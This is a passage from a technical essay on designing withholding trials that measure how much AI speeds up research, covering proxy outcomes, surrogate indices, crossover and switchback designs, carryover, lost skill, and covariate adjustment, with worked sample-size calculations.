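A proxy is an outcome that a lab measures because it arrives sooner or more often than the result the lab cares about. But AI may raise the proxy without raising the value of the research.

**Milestones** are the closest to final results. Suppose 40% of projects produce a convincing pilot result within a quarter and 25% of those go on to succeed, which gives the 10% success rate assumed earlier. If AI raises the share with a pilot result to 60%, the lab can detect the change in one quarter with 94 projects per group. If the additional pilot results are as good as the others, the final success rate rises to 15%. But if AI mainly helps weak ideas reach a pilot result and only 5% of the additional projects succeed, the final rate rises to 11%, a 1.1x gain rather than the 1.5x gain measured at the milestone.

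The lab could look for this problem by comparing how often projects succeed after a pilot result. In the second case, the rate falls from 25% to about 18%. Detecting that drop takes roughly 600 projects with pilot results in each group, so it is no easier than measuring final success directly.

Expert ratings give every project a score, including failed ones, so 300 researchers produce 300 scores a quarter. If we assume AI raises project quality by 0.3 standard deviations, the lab would need 350 projects in total with perfect reviewers. If we also assume that only 40% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects real quality, the lab would need about 870 projects with one reviewer each. Averaging three reviewers per project lowers that to about 520 projects but requires nearly 1,600 reviews.

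It is hard to keep reviewers from knowing which projects used AI. Hong and colleagues succeeded because their assessors received tubes of cells and DNA, mixed across the two groups. Reviewers may recognize a research report written with AI by its style, and the report may be clearer or longer than the work warrants. They could instead read the data and a short summary in a fixed format, though they would still be judging the importance of the results long before anyone knows it.

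Experiments are easy to count from a lab's computer logs, and a researcher may start dozens in a quarter. But an AI agent can launch runs that nobody needed, and extra runs may be a sign of poor planning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bing deliberately worsened its search results. Users put more effort into refining their queries, which might have looked like greater interest, but they gradually came back less often.

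Shared computing power creates another error. Suppose the lab's computers are always full and run 1,000 experiments a month. If agents help the AI group claim 600 of these and leave 400 for the AI-free group, the trial shows a 1.5x gain, although the lab still runs 1,000 experiments. Giving each group a fixed share of the computers would prevent this, but would also limit how many extra experiments AI could produce.

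**Merged code** is the most plentiful proxy. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed 7,524 code changes merged into the public repository for OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each change without AI, and Epoch AI took the median. It then divided those hours among the days the author worked on the change and totaled them by day for 41 core contributors.

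| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The growth in the last column suggests that AI is making some days extraordinarily productive, since nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day and still sleep. The 2.0% for the first quarter represents only two days. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.8% to 9.9% for the latest quarter, but this treats the days as independent. The same 41 people supplied all of them, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some large days may also result from how Epoch AI divided the hours, which it could not check against actual working time.

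A withholding trial could use the same method to compare code written with and without AI. On the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, but the models ranked changes in nearly the same order. If a model overestimates every change by the same factor, the error cancels when the lab compares the two groups on the log scale, but not if the model overestimates AI-written code by a larger factor, for example because that code is longer.

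Even accurate estimates would not measure the code's value. Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved and notes that longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable.

### Combining early measures into a predicted result

A lab can combine several proxies into a surrogate index, which predicts the final result from early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, tested the idea on a job-training program in California. They showed that employment data from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment rates over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants.

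A lab would start with past projects whose outcomes it knows. It would fit a model that predicts the chance of success from early measures, such as pilot results, ratings and experiments run, together with facts known before the project started. It would then use the model to predict the chance of success for every project in the trial and compare the average prediction between the two groups:

estimated effect = average predicted success with AI − average predicted success without AI

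Measuring each project's predicted chance of success, instead of whether it succeeded, can make a trial much more precise. At a success rate of 10%, a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the predicted chances have an assumed standard deviation of 0.1, the lab needs 63 projects per group instead of 680 to detect a five-percentage-point rise.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions that this method needs:

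- Nothing other than chance determines which projects get AI, apart from characteristics the lab has recorded. Randomization ensures this.
- AI affects the final result only through the early measures. This fails if, for example, researchers who delegate their code to an agent understand it less well and later miss an important anomaly.
- Early measures predict success in the trial as well as they did in the past. This fails if a merged code change meant more in 2024, when a person wrote most of it, than it does now.

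The past data can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose half of a lab's projects belong to strong researchers, who run 60 experiments a quarter and succeed 16% of the time, and the other half belong to researchers who run 30 and succeed 4% of the time. A model fitted to these records would add four percentage points to the predicted success rate for every ten additional experiments. If AI then raises the average number of experiments from 45 to 67.5, the model predicts that the success rate will rise from 10% to 19%. But if strong researchers succeed more often because they have better ideas, the extra experiments may not raise the success rate at all.

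*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes like this make the index overestimate long-term effects. They can also make it predict a gain when the true effect is a loss, which is called the surrogate paradox. Including each researcher's past success rate in the model would remove some of the error, depending on how well that rate reflects the researcher's ability.

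The narrow confidence interval does not reflect any of these errors. Drawing on a workshop with people from 15 online platforms, Sigerson and colleagues report that an index can give the narrowest intervals when its early measures explain little of the final outcome, because the predictions then barely vary. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the internet radio company Pandora, estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

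A lab could instead learn the index from past experiments, where randomization rules out hidden causes. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. Large platforms often have too few long experiments even though they run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a lab running its first withholding trial has none.

Platforms often do well with a much simpler index, the short-term version of the outcome they care about. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this works less well for rare events, such as travel bookings, and important research results are rarer still. The Netflix study also concluded that quick tests are worthwhile partly because the company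 can run more of them, which doesn't help a lab that runs one trial and wants one accurate number.

An index becomes less reliable once people start working toward it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity after seven days had predicted activity after 60 days. The platform could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, researchers who know that merged changes raise their predicted success can split one change into five.

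Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate an index without running some experiments long enough to see the final outcome. A lab would therefore have to keep some projects AI-free until they succeed or fail, because if a project gets AI back when the trial ends, its outcome no longer shows what happens without AI. With fifty finished projects in each group, the lab would detect the error in an index that predicts a 30% success rate when the true rate is 10%, but it could not reliably distinguish 15% from 10%.

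## Differences between researchers and within-person crossover designs

Researchers differ so much in speed that a lab can mistake chance differences between the groups for an effect of AI. In a crossover design, each person works both with and without AI, in random order, so the lab compares people with themselves. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but one period can affect the next, for example when someone working without AI uses code that an agent wrote the week before.

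### Three sources of variation

Suppose the lab records one number for each researcher-week (one researcher working for one week), the average log duration of the tasks finished that week. These numbers vary for three reasons:

- Some researchers are consistently faster than others or take on shorter tasks. The standard deviation of their long-run averages is σ_b.
- One researcher has good and bad weeks. The standard deviation around that person's own average is σ_w.
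- AI helps some people more than others. The standard deviation of its effect, on the log scale, is τ (tau). If the typical speedup is 1.25x and τ = 0.3, about two-thirds of researchers have speedups between 0.93x and 1.69x.

In a parallel trial, half of N people work without AI for all T weeks and the other half work with it. Averaging a person's T weeks shrinks the variance of the weekly noise to σ_w²/T but leaves σ_b² as it was. Each group has N/2 people, and the variances of the two group averages add up:

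variance of a parallel trial = 4(σ_b² + σ_w²/T)/N

In a crossover, each person spends T/2 weeks in each condition. The weekly noise in each of the two averages has a variance of 2σ_w²/T, so the noise in their difference has a variance of 4σ_w²/T. The person's usual speed is in both averages and cancels. The differences still vary from person to person because AI helps people unequally, which adds τ². Averaging over N people gives:

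variance of a crossover = (τ² + 4σ_w²/T)/N

The table gives the minimum detectable effect under both formulas for a group of 100 researchers, assuming σ_b = 0.5, σ_w = 0.6 and τ = 0.3.

| Weeks | Parallel trial | Crossover, to learn about researchers in general | Crossover, to learn about these 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44x | 1.29x | 1.27x |
| 4 | 1.39x | 1.21x | 1.18x |
| 8 | 1.36x | 1.16x | 1.13x |
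| 16 | 1.34x | 1.13x | 1.09x |
| No limit | 1.32x | 1.09x | 1.00x |

Extra weeks soon add little precision to the parallel trial. After eight weeks, differences between researchers (σ_b²) already account for 85% of its variance. Only adding people would reduce this part of the variance, because further measurement doesn't change which people are in which half.

The last column leaves out τ², which is in the formula because a different 100 researchers would have had a different average benefit from AI. If a lab enrolls its whole staff and wants only their average benefit, the choice of researchers adds no sampling error, and the variance is 4σ_w²/(NT). The lab needs τ² again if it wants to apply the result to next year's hires or to another company.

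A parallel trial gets no comparable benefit from enrolling the whole staff. Each person works in only one condition, so the estimate still depends on who is randomly assigned to each.

### How many people a crossover saves

*Overview of Trial Designs*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, quotes Stephen Senn's 1993 definition of a crossover as a trial that gives people sequences of treatments to study the differences between treatments. Medical researchers use a simple rule to work out how many fewer people a crossover needs than a parallel trial. The rule compares a parallel trial that measures everyone for one period with a crossover that measures everyone for two.

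With T = 1, the parallel trial has a variance of 4(σ_b² + σ_w²)/N. With T = 2, and leaving out τ², the crossover has a variance of 2σ_w²/N. For equal precision, the ratio of the two sample sizes has to be:

crossover people / parallel people = 2σ_w² / [4(σ_b² + σ_w²)] = (1 − ρ)/2

Here ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) is the correlation between one person's results in two periods. If ρ = 0, the crossover needs half as many people because it measures each person twice. If ρ = 0.8, it needs a tenth as many.

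Two medical trials used the rule. *Interactions between Mediterranean Diet Supplemented with Dairy Foods and the Gut Microbiota* assumed ρ = 0.5 for blood pressure, which reduced the number of volunteers from about 124 to 31. *The effect of aqueous extract of Iranian oak (Quercus brantii)* assumed ρ = 0.2, which reduced the number of patients from 77 to 31, or 35 allowing for dropouts.

The classical rule overstates the crossover's advantage when a lab can observe everyone for as long as it likes. If people in the parallel trial also contribute two periods, the ratio of crossover to parallel sample size becomes (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The assumed values σ_b = 0.5 and σ_w = 0.6 give ρ = 0.41. Under the classical rule, a crossover with 30 people then matches the power of a parallel trial with 100, but when both trials last two weeks the crossover needs 42.

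A crossover design gives these benefits only if the lab analyzes the data as pairs. *Cross-over trials*, lecture notes from the University of York, gives an example in which the p-value is 0.006 when each person is compared with themselves and 0.4 when the analysis ignores which measurements came from the same person.

### Randomizing tasks, days, weeks, people or teams

The weekly noise σ_w has two sources. Some weeks are bad from start to finish, for instance because a researcher is ill or the computers are overloaded, and the rest of the noise is luck in which tasks come up. If a researcher finishes five one-day tasks a week, each with σ = 1, task luck contributes 1/5 = 0.2 to the weekly variance of 0.36, and bad weeks contribute the other 0.16. Randomizing tasks within a week removes the variance from bad weeks, because both conditions share the same week.

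These are the minimum detectable effects for 100 people over eight weeks, when the lab wants to know about those 100 people:

| What chance assigns | Minimum detectable effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1.10x | People work on AI-free and AI-assisted tasks side by side |
| Days | 1.10x | Any task longer than a day mixes both conditions |
| Weeks | 1.13x | People can move work between weeks |
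| People | 1.36x | People who dislike the AI-free condition can refuse or leave |
| Teams of five | 1.46x | Only 20 units to randomize |

Randomizing weeks gives much more statistical power than randomizing people, but only slightly different power from randomizing tasks. A lab whose tasks take several weeks has little reason to randomize tasks rather than weeks, since each researcher would finish only two or three tasks during the trial.

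METR considered randomizing people instead of tasks, because programmers who lose AI for everything cannot choose which tasks to submit. It expected this to worsen selection in who takes part, since anyone who thought AI would help a lot would face weeks without it rather than a coin flip on each task.

Randomizing teams costs the most precision. Teammates share code, deadlines and a manager, so their results resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two members of the same team. The average of m members has a variance of:

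(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ICC]

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow compared with randomizing individuals. With five people per team, it is 1.4 for an assumed ICC of 0.1 and 2.2 for an ICC of 0.3.

The thresholds of 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors assume that the lab knows how noisy its data are, but with few teams it has to estimate the noise from a handful of numbers. *Panel Data and Experimental Design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2019) therefore takes both thresholds from the t distribution, which has heavier tails when data are scarce. The thresholds are 2.10 and 0.86 for 20 teams, and 2.78 and 0.94 for six. With six teams, this raises the minimum detectable effect by a third on the log scale.

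With six teams, a test that relies only on the random assignment cannot produce a significant result. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if the three AI-free teams are the three slowest, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Eight teams can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

A lab might still randomize whole teams to keep the two conditions apart, because a researcher without AI can ask a teammate to run an agent, and access rules on individual accounts would not prevent this. A design effect of 1.4 raises the required sample size about as much as letting people use AI on 15% of their AI-free tasks. But the design effect only adds noise, which the lab can measure, whereas secret AI use biases the estimate by an amount the lab may not know.

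Teams can also switch between conditions. For a team that completes m tasks in each of two periods, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect equivalent to:

1 + (m − 1)ICC − mη

Here the ICC is the correlation between tasks that one team does in the same period, and η is the correlation between tasks it does in different periods. With 25 tasks per period and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 if η = 0, so switching gains nothing. It falls to 2.15 if η = 0.05 and to 0.9 if η = 0.1. Switching therefore helps a lot when a team is stable from one period to the next, but little when it changes projects every month.

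### Switching the whole lab at once

Giving AI to half the staff can distort results when staff compete for shared resources, such as the lab's computers. A switchback experiment avoids this by turning the treatment on and off for a whole system. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing method. If only some drivers get the new prices, the others change their behavior too, so the company switches the entire city between the old and new methods.

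In a whole-lab switchback, everyone loses AI in the same weeks, so 100 people over eight weeks provide only eight independent assignments. If events such as outages and launch deadlines shift everyone's log durations together, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from week to week, the variance of the estimate is 4(0.2² + 0.6²/100)/8 = 0.022. With t thresholds for eight weeks, the minimum detectable effect is 1.64x, and doubling the staff to 200 lowers it only to 1.62x. Adding people therefore stops helping in this design, as adding weeks does in a parallel trial.

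If the researchers can work independently, staggering the schedule so that half of them have AI in any given week is much better. Lab-wide events then affect both conditions equally and cancel out. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs of this kind for experiments on many items in online stores. These designs combine the power gained from balancing with protection against carryover.

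### Work postponed until AI is back

Someone who knows that AI will return on Monday has a good reason to postpone coding until then, and this affects the result even when everyone follows the rules.

Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week equally between coding, which AI makes three times as fast, and other work, which AI doesn't speed up. A week without AI yields 40 hours' worth of unaided work and a week with it yields 20 × 3 + 20 = 80, a speedup of 2x. Now suppose the researcher spends the same total time on each kind of work but saves all the coding for the AI week and does everything else in the AI-free week. The AI-free week still yields 40 hours' worth, but the AI week yields 120, so the trial shows a speedup of 3x.

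In METR's second trial, programmers kept tasks suited to AI out of the experiment, which made AI look less useful. Saving such tasks for the AI weeks of a crossover makes AI look more useful. A trial in which people do both could overestimate or underestimate AI's usefulness.

Bojinov and colleagues assume that results in one period don't depend on treatments in later periods. That assumption is safe for ride-hailing, where passengers don't know the next hour's price, but researchers who see a schedule can plan around it. The lab can keep the schedule secret and draw each person's condition on Monday morning. If the draws are independent coin flips, some people get an uneven split of weeks, which loses about an eighth of the information in an eight-week trial. Researchers in an AI-free week also still know they have an even chance of getting AI back the next Monday.

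Fixing the order of work is more effective. Each researcher lists the coming tasks, software puts them in a random order, and the researcher follows that order whatever the condition. This is less realistic, because urgent work always interrupts, and the lab would have to log every exception. In METR's first trial, programmers received their assignments in batches and chose the order themselves. Becker and colleagues noted that the programmers might have done the AI-free tasks when they had the most energy, which would have made AI look worse. Nobody reported doing so, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

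A lab can also test for postponement afterward. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a randomization test for such anticipation effects. A simple check is to compare AI-free weeks just before an AI week with AI-free weeks just before another AI-free week. Each kind makes up only about a quarter of the data, so this comparison has a standard error about 1.4 times that of the main result and would miss moderate postponement.

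Longer blocks of weeks make postponement harder, since a task that can wait until Monday usually can't wait six weeks.

### Code and plans left over from AI weeks

Carryover is an effect of one period that lasts into the next. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, William Cochran first discussed this risk formally in 1939. In a withholding trial, a researcher may spend an AI-free week finishing code that an agent wrote, or following a plan made with AI's help. If a quarter of AI's benefit (on the log scale) carries over into AI-free weeks, a true speedup of 1.25x appears as 1.18x, and the lab needs 1.8 times as much data to detect it. Carryover can also make AI look better than it is, for example if researchers spend their AI-free weeks repairing agent-written code that they never read closely.

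The usual remedy is a washout, in which the lab discards the first part of every block. Dropping the first week loses a quarter of the data with four-week blocks and half with two-week blocks. This can still be the better choice. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies systems in which carryover fades at a steady rate. With a standard switchback, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment. With a well-chosen washout, it shrinks almost as fast as T^(−1/2), the rate without carryover.

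Bojinov and colleagues worked out when to randomize a person's condition if carryover lasts m periods (here, weeks). They use a week's result only if the person was also in the same condition for the previous m weeks. Randomizing often makes such runs rare, but randomizing too seldom leaves few independent comparisons. To minimize the worst-case error, they flip a fair coin about once every m weeks, with longer blocks at the start and end.

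For a 12-week trial with two weeks of carryover, that means coin flips at the start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. On average, seven of each researcher's 12 weeks are usable, compared with only 2.5 if the lab flipped a coin every week. The best design without carryover is almost the same as the best one for a single period of carryover, so a lab that sets its blocks to the length of carryover it expects loses little if there turns out to be none.

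The lab still has to know roughly how long carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* provides a test for carryover, but its tests of average effects require carryover to be shorter than a block. If carryover fills the whole block, the lab can rely only on each person's first period, as in a parallel trial. In the two-week example, with σ_b = 0.5 and σ_w = 0.6, this would raise the variance by a factor of 3.4, from 0.0072 to 0.0244. A washout also can't remove a year of agent-written code from the lab's repositories, so every AI-free week starts from that code.

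*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists cases in which switchbacks may be unsuitable. Frontier research plausibly fits at least three of them: large carryover, burdensome switching and a rapidly changing system. If the lab adopts a stronger model halfway through the trial, the AI condition changes.

### Lost unaided skill

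People who have stopped writing code by hand are likely to be slowest in their first days without AI. Becker and colleagues warned that as programmers' unaided skills fade, a measured speedup could come mostly from worse work without AI rather than better work with it.

Suppose AI's true speedup is 1.25x for researchers who are used to working without it, and that a researcher who loses AI is at first a further 1.2x slower, with this penalty halving every two weeks on the log scale. These are assumptions, as nobody seems to have measured how quickly researchers recover. The measured speedup would be 1.5x in the first AI-free week and 1.34x over an eight-week AI-free block. Dropping the block's first four weeks would lower the estimate to 1.29x, but this discards half of the AI-free data and still leaves some of the bias. A crossover that alternates every week gives people no time to recover,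 so it would measure close to 1.5x.

Plotting the speedup against weeks since AI was withdrawn would show how much of it comes from the sudden loss of AI, but each point would use only a fraction of the data.

### Weeks that resemble each other

The formulas for T weeks assume that noise in one week is unrelated to noise in the next. In practice, a researcher stuck on a hard project one week is probably still stuck the next. This dependence between weeks is called serial correlation.

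McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, argued that economists should repeatedly measure outcomes that are noisy and not strongly correlated over time, such as business profits, because measurements at short intervals average out the noise. His formula assumes that any two periods are equally correlated, however far apart they are. Burlig and colleagues showed that real data usually break this assumption, because neighboring periods are more strongly correlated than distant ones. Researchers who used McKenzie's formula therefore planned short trials that were far larger than necessary and long trials that were far too small.

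In the paper's formula for a trial that compares people before and after a change, correlation among weeks in the same condition reduces precision, because each new week partly repeats the last. Correlation between weeks in different conditions increases precision, because the shared noise cancels in the difference. In a short trial, the weeks on either side of the switch are close together, and the gain from cancellation outweighs the loss from repetition. In a long trial, most of those weeks are far apart, so less of the noise cancels.

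For a crossover, this favors frequent switching. The table assumes an eight-week trial in which the noise in neighboring weeks has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional week of separation. Variances are multiples of the variance that eight weeks with uncorrelated noise would give.

| Length of each block | Variance, all weeks used | Variance, first week of each block dropped |
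|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.39 | no data left |
| 2 weeks | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| 4 weeks | 1.62 | 2.10 |

Without carryover, alternating every week gives the lowest variance, and a single switch halfway through gives four times as much. If the lab has to drop the first week of each block, two-week blocks are best. Lost skill and postponed work are both reasons to use longer blocks. No block length suits all of these problems, so the lab has to decide which concerns it most. Researchers can also easily predict a strict alternation, which makes it easier to postpone work.

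Serial correlation is the only problem that a lab can measure in advance without withholding AI from anyone. Burlig and colleagues provide a method and free software for estimating it from existing data, such as a year of weekly task records.

### Which researchers benefit

METR's first trial estimated a separate effect for each of its 16 programmers and found that 75% were slower with AI. Each programmer completed about 15 tasks, so with a residual standard deviation of 0.62, the standard error for one person is 2 × 0.62/√15, or about 0.32. If AI had made every programmer exactly 19% slower, about 71% of the individual estimates would have shown a slowdown, so the 75% figure is little evidence that AI helped the other quarter.

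In METR's study, Becker and colleagues left per-person adjustments out of their main analysis because differences in speed between programmers explained little of the variation that remained after accounting for their forecasts. People who take on longer tasks also forecast longer times, so the forecasts had already captured most of σ_b. A lab without forecasts would have to remove σ_b through its study design.

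The evidence for differences between tasks is somewhat better. Programmers were no slower with AI on tasks where they had forecast that it would cut their time by at least a third, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast gain shrank. They misjudged the average effect but had some idea of where AI would help most. However, METR had too little data to be confident in such comparisons.

A March 2026 reanalysis of METR's second trial estimated an overall time saving of 6%, as well as an effect for each programmer. It estimated the individual effects with a mixed-effects model, which assumes that they vary around a common average and pulls each person's estimate toward that average to allow for noise. The model's average saving was 7%, and the programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25%, a speedup of 1.33x. The analysis did not give uncertainties for these figures.

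A rough guess at τ is possible. The largest of 57 draws from a normal distribution is usually about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If each person completed 14 tasks with a residual standard deviation of 0.82, the shrinkage toward the average implies that τ is roughly 0.2. One extreme value is a weak basis for an estimate, and 0.2 may also be too low for a lab, because programmers with the highest expectations of AI tended to stay out of the trial.

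Finding out which individuals benefit takes far more data than detecting an average benefit. With σ = 1, detecting an average speedup of 1.25x takes 630 tasks, which a group of 100 can supply with six or seven tasks each. Detecting the same speedup separately for every person takes 630 tasks from each of them, or 63,000 in all.

Comparing two groups of researchers takes fewer tasks, but still many. Suppose a lab wants to know whether AI helps senior staff more than junior staff, and half the tasks come from each group. The estimated effect for each group has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the estimated difference between the groups has four times the variance. If the senior speedup is 1.25 times the junior one, detecting the gap takes about 2,520 tasks. Detecting a gap half that size on the log scale takes about 10,000.

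Even showing that the effect of AI differs between people is hard. With 100 people, σ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the lab would need about 42 tasks per person, or 4,200 in total, to detect this variation. With 15 tasks per person, real differences would account for only 13% of the variance in the individual estimates, so a manager who used them to decide who should get the most expensive AI tools would be choosing mostly by chance. Raising the share due to real differences to 80% would take 400 tasks per person.

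Doctors sometimes run an N-of-1 trial to find out which treatment works better for a single patient, who switches between treatments many times. *N-of-1 Design and Its Applications to Personalized Treatment Studies* describes a version that assigns each patient to whichever drug worked at least 10% better for them. The number of patients it needs falls in proportion to the number of switches, so it suits symptoms that patients can record every day. But one researcher would need 3,460 tasks to detect a 1.1x speedup at σ = 1, which would take more than 13 years at five tasks a week.

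## Reducing noise with information collected before randomization

Comparing researchers with themselves removes differences between people, but tasks also vary, and some take an hour while others take a month. Much of this variation is predictable. If a researcher forecasts two hours for one task and forty for another, the second will usually take longer, and the lab can subtract the predictable part of the difference before comparing the two conditions. Statisticians call this covariate adjustment. A covariate is any fact recorded about a task or person, such as a forecast, past output or the type of work.

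### What a forecast is worth

R² is the share of an outcome's variance that the covariates predict. If they predict a share R² of the variance in log task times, the unexplained variance is σ²(1 − R²), and the sample-size formula becomes:

total tasks ≈ 31.4 σ²(1 − R²) / (ln s)²

The required sample therefore falls to 1 − R² of its former size. If σ = 1 and forecasts reduce the residual standard deviation to 0.62, the variance falls to 0.62², or 0.38, so R² is also 0.62, by coincidence. The number of tasks needed to detect a 1.25x speedup then falls from about 630 to 240. With the sample held at 600 tasks, the minimum detectable effect falls from 1.26x to 1.15x.

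With one covariate, R² is the square of its correlation with the outcome, so mediocre forecasts help little. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of tasks needed by 9%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. A 62% reduction requires a correlation of 0.78.

Becker and colleagues report that METR's programmers' forecasts correlated with actual hours at 0.59 for AI-free tasks and 0.64 for AI-allowed ones, an R² of 0.35 to 0.41. The trial's residual standard deviation was as low as 0.62 partly because its tasks were short and had a raw standard deviation of only about 0.85. A lab with σ = 1 and forecasts of the same quality would have a residual standard deviation of about 0.8 and need roughly 400 tasks, so the estimate of 240 is optimistic.

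### METR's regression

Becker and colleagues used the programmers' forecasts of unaided time in this equation, which they fitted to all the completed tasks in METR's first trial:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

Here AI is 1 if AI was allowed, as decided by a coin flip, and 0 if it was not. The constant α sets the general level, β is the effect of allowing AI, δ is how steeply actual time rises with forecast time, and ε is the remainder. Least squares finds the α, β and δ that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

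Suppose one task is forecast to take 2 hours and takes 2.4, and another is forecast to take 40 hours and takes 48. Their log times differ by ln 20, or 3.0, which is much larger than any plausible effect of AI. But both tasks ran 20% over forecast, so if δ = 1 they have the same remainder. In effect, β measures the difference in overruns with and without AI.

METR's estimate of β was 0.174. Since e^0.174 is 1.19, this is the 19% slowdown that METR reported.

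The forecasts can be badly biased without harming the result. If every programmer forecast a third too little time, the error would go into α and leave β unchanged. If the forecasts were useless, least squares would set δ close to zero and the result would be close to the plain comparison of log times. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) call this the "do no harm" property in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*.

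A simpler method, dividing each task's actual time by its forecast, lacks this protection because it fixes δ at 1. If forecasts and outcomes have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, division leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the original variance, while regression leaves 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.6, division removes 20% of the variance and regression removes 36%. Below ρ = 0.5, division makes the estimate noisier than using no forecast.

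Adjustment also corrected for a chance imbalance in METR's randomization. The AI-allowed tasks were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the AI-free tasks. That gap is about one standard error, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.28), but it was enough to affect the estimate. Without adjustment, average hours were 34% higher with AI.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the public data and, after adjusting for the imbalance, got a slowdown of 19% for the typical task and 24% for total time. Chance therefore explains about ten points of the 34%, and the choice of estimand explains another five. For total time, Lijo recommends Poisson regression, which models average hours directly and can include the same forecasts.

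### Why the forecast must come before the coin flip

Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour task to eight hours, and researchers forecast perfectly but only after they know the condition. They forecast eight hours with AI and ten without it, and the tasks take exactly that long. Because the forecasts account for the whole difference, a regression that adjusts for them estimates that AI has no effect. If the forecasts absorbed only half of the effect on the log scale, a 1.25x speedup would appear as 1.12x.

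A lab can prevent this with software that locks the forecast before it randomly assigns the condition. The same rule excludes any covariate that AI could change during the task. If AI makes code longer, for example, adjusting for lines written would compare AI-assisted tasks with AI-free tasks that were larger to begin with, and AI would look faster than it is.

### Each researcher's past output

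Another way to use earlier information is to give each researcher a separate constant in the regression, called a fixed effect. In METR's trial, these constants added little because the forecasts already reflected how long each person's tasks usually took.

Fixed effects also reduce precision. If each person does m tasks under independent coin flips, estimating a constant for each person uses up about 1/m of the information. METR's programmers averaged 15 tasks each, so the loss would have been about 7%. In a lab where 300 researchers do two tasks each, the loss would be half, because about half of the researchers would have both tasks in the same condition and their data would add nothing to the estimate of AI's effect.

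Past output achieves much the same with a single number per person. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a version called CUPED for website experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing:

adjusted outcome = outcome − θ × (past outcome − average past outcome)

θ is the covariance of the past and present outcomes divided by the variance of the past one. Someone who was already above average has their result lowered accordingly. The answer is the same as from a regression that includes past output. At Bing it reduced variance by about half, which is equivalent to doubling the number of users.

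CUPED is most useful when a lab randomizes people, since a parallel trial can't compare the same person with and without AI. The table uses the earlier assumptions for a parallel trial of 100 researchers over eight weeks (σ_b = 0.5 between people and σ_w = 0.6 from week to week).

| Weeks of past records | Variance removed | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.36x |
| 1 | 35% | 1.28x |
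| 4 | 62% | 1.21x |
| 8 | 72% | 1.18x |
| 26 | 80% | 1.14x |

With six months of records, the parallel trial nearly matches a crossover of the same length (1.13x), and nobody has to switch conditions. However, the calculation assumes that people's usual speeds stay constant. If a researcher moved from engineering to theory in March, their January records would do little to predict their speed after the move.

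Past output recorded with AI may also be a poor guide to how people work without it, since some of the fastest researchers may be fast because they direct agents well. A lab can allow for this by estimating a separate θ for each condition. If past output predicts 72% of the variance among people who keep AI but only 30% among those who lose it, the adjustment removes about half the variance in the trial as a whole.

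In a trial that randomizes tasks, past output does little to reduce noise further, because each person already works in both conditions and the forecasts reflect their usual pace.

### Rare successes are hard to predict

Adjustment reduces noise much less when the outcome is yes-or-no. In the earlier example, half of a lab's projects belonged to strong researchers who succeeded 16% of the time and half to others who succeeded 4% of the time. The variance between the two kinds of researcher is 0.06², or 0.0036, while the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% average rate is 0.09. Even if the lab knew who the strong researchers were, R² would be only 0.04, and the number of projects per group needed to detect a rise from 10% to 15% would fall from 680 to about 650.

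In practice, the lab knows only who succeeded recently. In this example, one quarter's success or failure predicts the next quarter's with an R² of 0.0016, so adjusting for it reduces the required sample by about one project per group.

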